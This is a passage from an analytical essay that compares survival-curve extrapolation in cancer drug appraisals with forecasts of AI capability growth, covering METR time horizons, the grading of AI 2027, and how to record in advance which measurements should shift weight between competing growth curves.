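| 24 months | 455.3 | 453.8 | −6.0 points | −2.0 points |

The log-normal had the best AIC at the first two cuts but lost its lead at the third, and by 36 months it was more than 6 points behind the best spline. The spline forecast better throughout, but AIC didn't favour it until most of the data being forecast had already come in.

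Both curves matched 12-month survival to within a percentage point, but their errors at 36 months were many times larger because the survival curve flattened after the first data cut. Choosing the spline at 12 months would have removed only about a third of the error.

A larger trial, CheckMate 025, compared nivolumab with everolimus, an older drug that does not work through the immune system, in 821 people with kidney cancer. Analysts fitted six types of model to data cuts at 15, 27 and 39 months and checked them against five-year data. For everolimus, most forecasts were reasonable. For nivolumab, mixture models, which divide patients into groups with different outlooks, overestimated five-year survival, while every other type underestimated it. At every cut, a log-logistic curve with the same shape for both drugs did well, and a piecewise model with a constant hazard in the tail did badly.

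In *Assessing the Performance of Alternative Methods for Estimating Long-Term Survival Benefit*, Monnickendam ran this kind of test on many immunotherapy trials, using 13 types of model. Early fits underestimated later survival in 184 of 271 cases. With longer follow-up, estimates of average lifetime survival rose by more than 20 per cent in 122 of 270 cases. Log-logistic and log-normal estimates changed least, and Monnickendam suggests using these two curves when data are immature. Cure models fitted to immature data were unreliable.

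However, a stable estimate can still be wrong, and nobody can check it against the true average until almost every patient has died. In the avelumab trial, the log-logistic and log-normal curves were too low at each of the first three data cuts. The two studies' results are more consistent on the direction of error than on which curve is best. Even the direction may apply only to immunotherapies, whose long-term survivors are hard to identify in early data.

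The forecasts that companies submit to NICE have done better on average. *A review and validation of overall survival extrapolation in health technology assessments* (2018) compared the forecasts in ten immunotherapy appraisals with later data, on average nine months after the original data ended. Companies' forecasts of the share of patients alive were 1.9 percentage points too low on average, and ranged from 9.2 points too low to 4.6 too high. The review describes this as reasonably accurate. But according to Kearns and colleagues, cancer appraisals at NICE extrapolate to about 25 years on average, so a nine-month test checks only the easiest part of the forecast.

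Checking curves against longer follow-up may not show which one to choose either. For ipilimumab in melanoma, NICE's model and a cure model both came close to the observed five-year survival. Bullement and colleagues report that the two models' predictions diverge considerably after that, and that no data yet show which is right.

### Growth-curve contests in technology forecasting

In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues collected cost and production records for 62 technologies and back-tested six forecasting formulas on them. Wright's law, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, performed best. Moore's law, in which cost falls exponentially over time, was a very close second.

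The two formulas performed almost equally well because production tends to grow exponentially, and when it does, they give the same forecast. Extrapolating AI capabilities against calendar time or effective compute likewise gives the same forecast as long as inputs grow steadily.

The study supports a constant percentage rate as a default for technology in general, but it is weak evidence against a ceiling on AI capability. None of the six formulas levels off over time, and they describe costs, which can keep falling by the same percentage for decades without reaching a limit.

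In 1998, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam compared 29 growth curves from the forecasting literature, all of which level off, and grouped them by when growth is fastest. On simulated data, identifying the right group was easier than identifying the best single curve, and combined forecasts tended to be more accurate than individual ones. This agrees with the simulated medical trials, in which averaging curves usually matched or beat selecting one.

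### Scoring forecasts of AI progress

Forecasts of AI progress now have a short track record. Ge and colleagues' forecast of a plateau has already failed, but most other forecasts are harder to score.

None of the dates predicted by Moss's four trends has arrived yet, and the earliest date in any of the 95 per cent intervals for a one-month horizon is March 2027, but the growth rates can already be compared with later data. Moss's linear trend goes from a one-month horizon to a 125-year horizon in 46 months. That is about 10.6 doublings, which implies a constant doubling time of 4.4 months. METR's latest estimate is 3.6 months, which favours the two accelerating trends and counts against the saturating one, under which doublings should be getting longer. But METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 ran from 107 to 161 days, or 3.5 to 5.3 months, so this difference is no reason to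 drop the linear trend.

Cotra's forecast for the end of 2026 can almost be scored. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a median horizon of 24 hours and a 60 per cent chance of a horizon between 15 and 40 hours. METR measured 40 hours in November, at the top of that range. A well-calibrated forecaster should see a result at least that high one time in five, so the forecast was low but not a failure.

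Cotra had abandoned the original forecast by March. The estimated time horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 12 hours, and the model had solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least once. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* argues that after ten more months of progress, AI was unlikely to still be failing half of all 24-hour tasks. That was correct. But Cotra's new guess, that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, was 1.3 doublings above the November figure, while the original median was only 0.7 doublings below it. Unless a much stronger model appears in December, the revision will have made the forecast worse. The new guess relied on the middle of Opus 4.6's very wide interval.

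### Grading *AI 2027*

In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) grade the predictions of their own scenario, *AI 2027*. They express the result as a pace, where 1 means that reality moved as fast as the scenario. For example, the scenario had the leading AI company's valuation rise from $300 billion in April 2025 to $500 billion in June. OpenAI reached $500 billion in October, so the rise took six months instead of two, a pace of about a third.

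Other measures gave different results. The scenario predicted a score of 85 per cent by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, but the best actual score was 74.5 per cent. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo put overall progress at about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. They averaged the predictions within each category before combining them. Averaging the individual predictions directly gives 75 per cent, and their median is 84 per cent, but Lifland and Kokotajlo considered both worse indicators. The result also depends on the reference curve. METR's 80 per cent time horizon was advancing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of the scenario's timelines model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve the group originally published, which contained an error.

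They raised their estimate of the overall pace to about 75 per cent in July, and Lifland and colleagues put it at 70 to 90 per cent in August. The increase could mean that progress was speeding up or that the later data covered different predictions. Either way, a single pace is a poor basis for predicting a date. If the whole scenario ran at 65 per cent of its predicted pace, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, instead of falling within 2027. When the group also allowed for slower growth in computing power and staff, the period became mid-2028 to mid-2030.

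### The miss of November 2026

Less than three months after the August grading, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment of Anthropic to calculate that AI was making AI progress 1.7 times as fast. This speed-up was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be true because the grading measures how far AI has progressed, while the speed-up measures how fast it is progressing now.

Even in the most aggressive version of the group's model, a speed-up that large had less than a 4 per cent chance. In August, Kokotajlo had estimated a 50 per cent chance that an AI would outperform the best human researchers by the end of 2028. After the revision, all the authors thought such an AI would probably arrive in 2027, and they gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to do all office work would arrive before 2028.

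The group got its median of February 2027 by keeping only the simulated futures that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which treats METR's figure as exact. A less strict method weights each future by how probable METR's estimate would be if that future were real.

Suppose AI speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7 in 4 per cent of simulated futures and about 1.2 in the rest. METR would not have been surprised by total progress at 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate, and it attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI. METR calculates that this range is equivalent to an AI speed-up of about 1.2 to 2.6, which puts the slow futures at its lower edge. If that edge is two standard deviations from the centre, METR's estimate is about seven times as probable in a fast future as in a slow one. The table shows the resulting probability of a fast future. The last column is for a forecaster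 who thinks there is a one-in-three chance that the simulation is badly wrong and that, if it is, the two speeds are equally likely.

| How much more probable the estimate is in a fast future | Weight on fast futures if the simulation is trusted | Weight if it may be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Equally probable | 4% | 19% |
| 7 times | 23% | 63% |
| 50 times | 68% | 92% |
| Estimate treated as exact | 100% | 100% |

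The size of the update therefore depends on whether the forecaster doubts the measurement or the model. The group mostly doubted the model, with good reason, since a model that gives an event a 4 per cent chance loses credibility when the event seems to happen. But until the fault is found, it is hard to say which of the model's other outputs are still reliable.

Anthropic's redactions also make the measurement hard for others to check, and METR writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A forecaster who uses the figure is therefore relying on METR's judgement, which may be good but which others cannot reproduce.

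Some of the group's other methods do not depend on METR's 80 per cent figure. Extending Anthropic employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work gives mid-2028, and extending the company's figures on how many research tasks it has automated gives late 2027. Both rely on Anthropic's accounts of its own progress, so they may share a bias. They support a date later than February 2027 but earlier than the dates the group previously forecast.

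The AI Futures Project's successive revisions provide another check. A forecaster who uses all the evidence shouldn't be able to predict the direction of the next revision, because any predictable change should already be in the forecast. The group's December 2025 model gave dates three to five years later than its previous model, and every revision since has moved them earlier. Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in April 2026, then to November 2027 in August. The forecasts for AI researchers moved earlier again in November. If each direction is equally likely, three revisions in a row will agree one time in four by chance, so this is only a hint that the group was reacting too slowly.

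### Deciding before the data mature

Health agencies also have to act on forecasts that later data may overturn. England uses managed access, the provisional funding that nivolumab received through the Cancer Drugs Fund. The company signs two agreements, one specifying the data to be collected and one setting a confidential discount. The funding period usually lasts no more than five years, after which NICE appraises the drug again and decides whether to fund it permanently.

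Kang and Cairns (2022) describe the first version of the fund, introduced in 2010–2011, as having no clear criteria for drugs to enter or leave, which put it under unsustainable financial pressure. The 2016 reform added criteria for both.

The reassessments show how much survival estimates change. *Comparing Outcomes Pre- and Post-Cancer Drugs Fund* (Simmons, Lilley and Lee, 2022) found usable estimates for 13 appraisals, 11 of which were for immunotherapies.

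| | Average at entry | Average at exit | Range of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the new drug | 4.62 years | 5.07 years | −24% to +46% |
| Survival on the comparison treatment | 3.32 years | 3.62 years | −35% to +86% |
| Survival gain | 1.30 years | 1.46 years | −0.45 to +1.19 years |

The average gain rose by 12 per cent, and Simmons and colleagues conclude that the first estimates were fairly accurate. The drug industry's trade association funded the work. The average also conceals large errors in both directions, since the gain rose for seven drugs and fell for six. Such errors can cancel for a health service that funds many drugs, but not for an AI forecaster, who is forecasting a single future.

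The exit figures are also extrapolations, from data with only a few more years of follow-up, so they aren't the true values either. Afsardeir reports in *Bridging the Uncertainty* that NICE recommended 23 of the 24 drugs it reappraised between February 2022 and March 2025, and that companies' estimated gains were broadly similar at entry and exit. In *Does Participation in the UK Cancer Drugs Fund Resolve Uncertainty*, Okediji, Austin and colleagues give a preliminary analysis of 12 drugs whose agreements named 30 uncertainties. Reassessment resolved 37 per cent of these and left 47 per cent unresolved. The relative benefit had shrunk slightly for four of the drugs.

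One reason is that most companies waited for the next data cut of the same trial, which Simmons and colleagues found often added little follow-up. Another is that a trial may not represent ordinary care. NICE reports that patients treated through the fund often died sooner, and stopped treatment sooner, than patients in the trials. Following only the trial patients for longer would not have shown this, just as longer runs of METR's tasks won't show how AI performs on work that is hard to check.

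### Recording the deciding observation in advance

As in managed access, an AI forecaster can write down, before the data arrive, which measurement will change the weight given to each curve, on what date and by how much. This prevents the forecaster from explaining away an awkward result or overreacting to a striking one.

Anthropic has already set a threshold of this kind. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the safety policy Anthropic put into effect in July 2026 defines "dramatic acceleration" as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its filing to go public that it might meet the threshold imminently, while Cotra reads METR's report as showing that it already has. They could disagree because the definition doesn't specify which measure or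 baseline to use. METR's ratio was 1.9 against Anthropic's own past but 1.4 when it included all developers.

A usable rule for time horizons has to specify those details. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to four curves that start from 40 hours in November 2026. The first doubles every 196 days and the second every 3.6 months. The third and fourth also start with a doubling time of 3.6 months, but the third is a logistic curve with a ceiling of 500 hours, and the fourth is a superexponential in which each doubling takes 8 per cent less time than the one before.

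The date should be late enough for the curves' predictions to diverge. In May 2027 they predict between 76 and 131 hours, a range of less than one doubling, which is too narrow for a single measurement to tell the curves apart. In November 2027 they predict about 145 hours for the slow exponential, 230 for the logistic curve, 400 for the fast exponential and 530 for the superexponential. The table gives the weights that would follow from three possible results, assuming METR's measurement has its usual error of a factor of two either way.

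| Longest horizon measured in November 2027 | Slow exponential | Logistic, 500-hour ceiling | Fast exponential | Superexponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 hours | 68% | 30% | 1% | Under 1% |
| 400 hours | 1% | 15% | 49% | 36% |
| 800 hours | 0% | Under 1% | 23% | 77% |

A result of 400 hours would nearly rule out the slow exponential but do little to distinguish the fast exponential from the superexponential. A second measurement in November 2028 could separate those two, which predict about 4,100 and 22,600 hours for that date. The slow exponential and the logistic curve are close again by then, at about 530 and 450 hours, so the forecaster would need both measurements to tell them apart by the growth between the two dates.

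These weights shift too much because the calculation treats the 40-hour start and each curve's parameters as exact. Simulating each curve with uncertain parameters would give smaller shifts. The record should also specify what to do if METR changes its tasks again, or if its longest tasks are too short to measure the newest systems. If the tasks are too short, the result is only a minimum, like the survival time of a patient who is still alive when a trial ends. A result of "at least 300 hours" would still be strong evidence against the slow exponential, but it couldn't distinguish between the two fastest curves.
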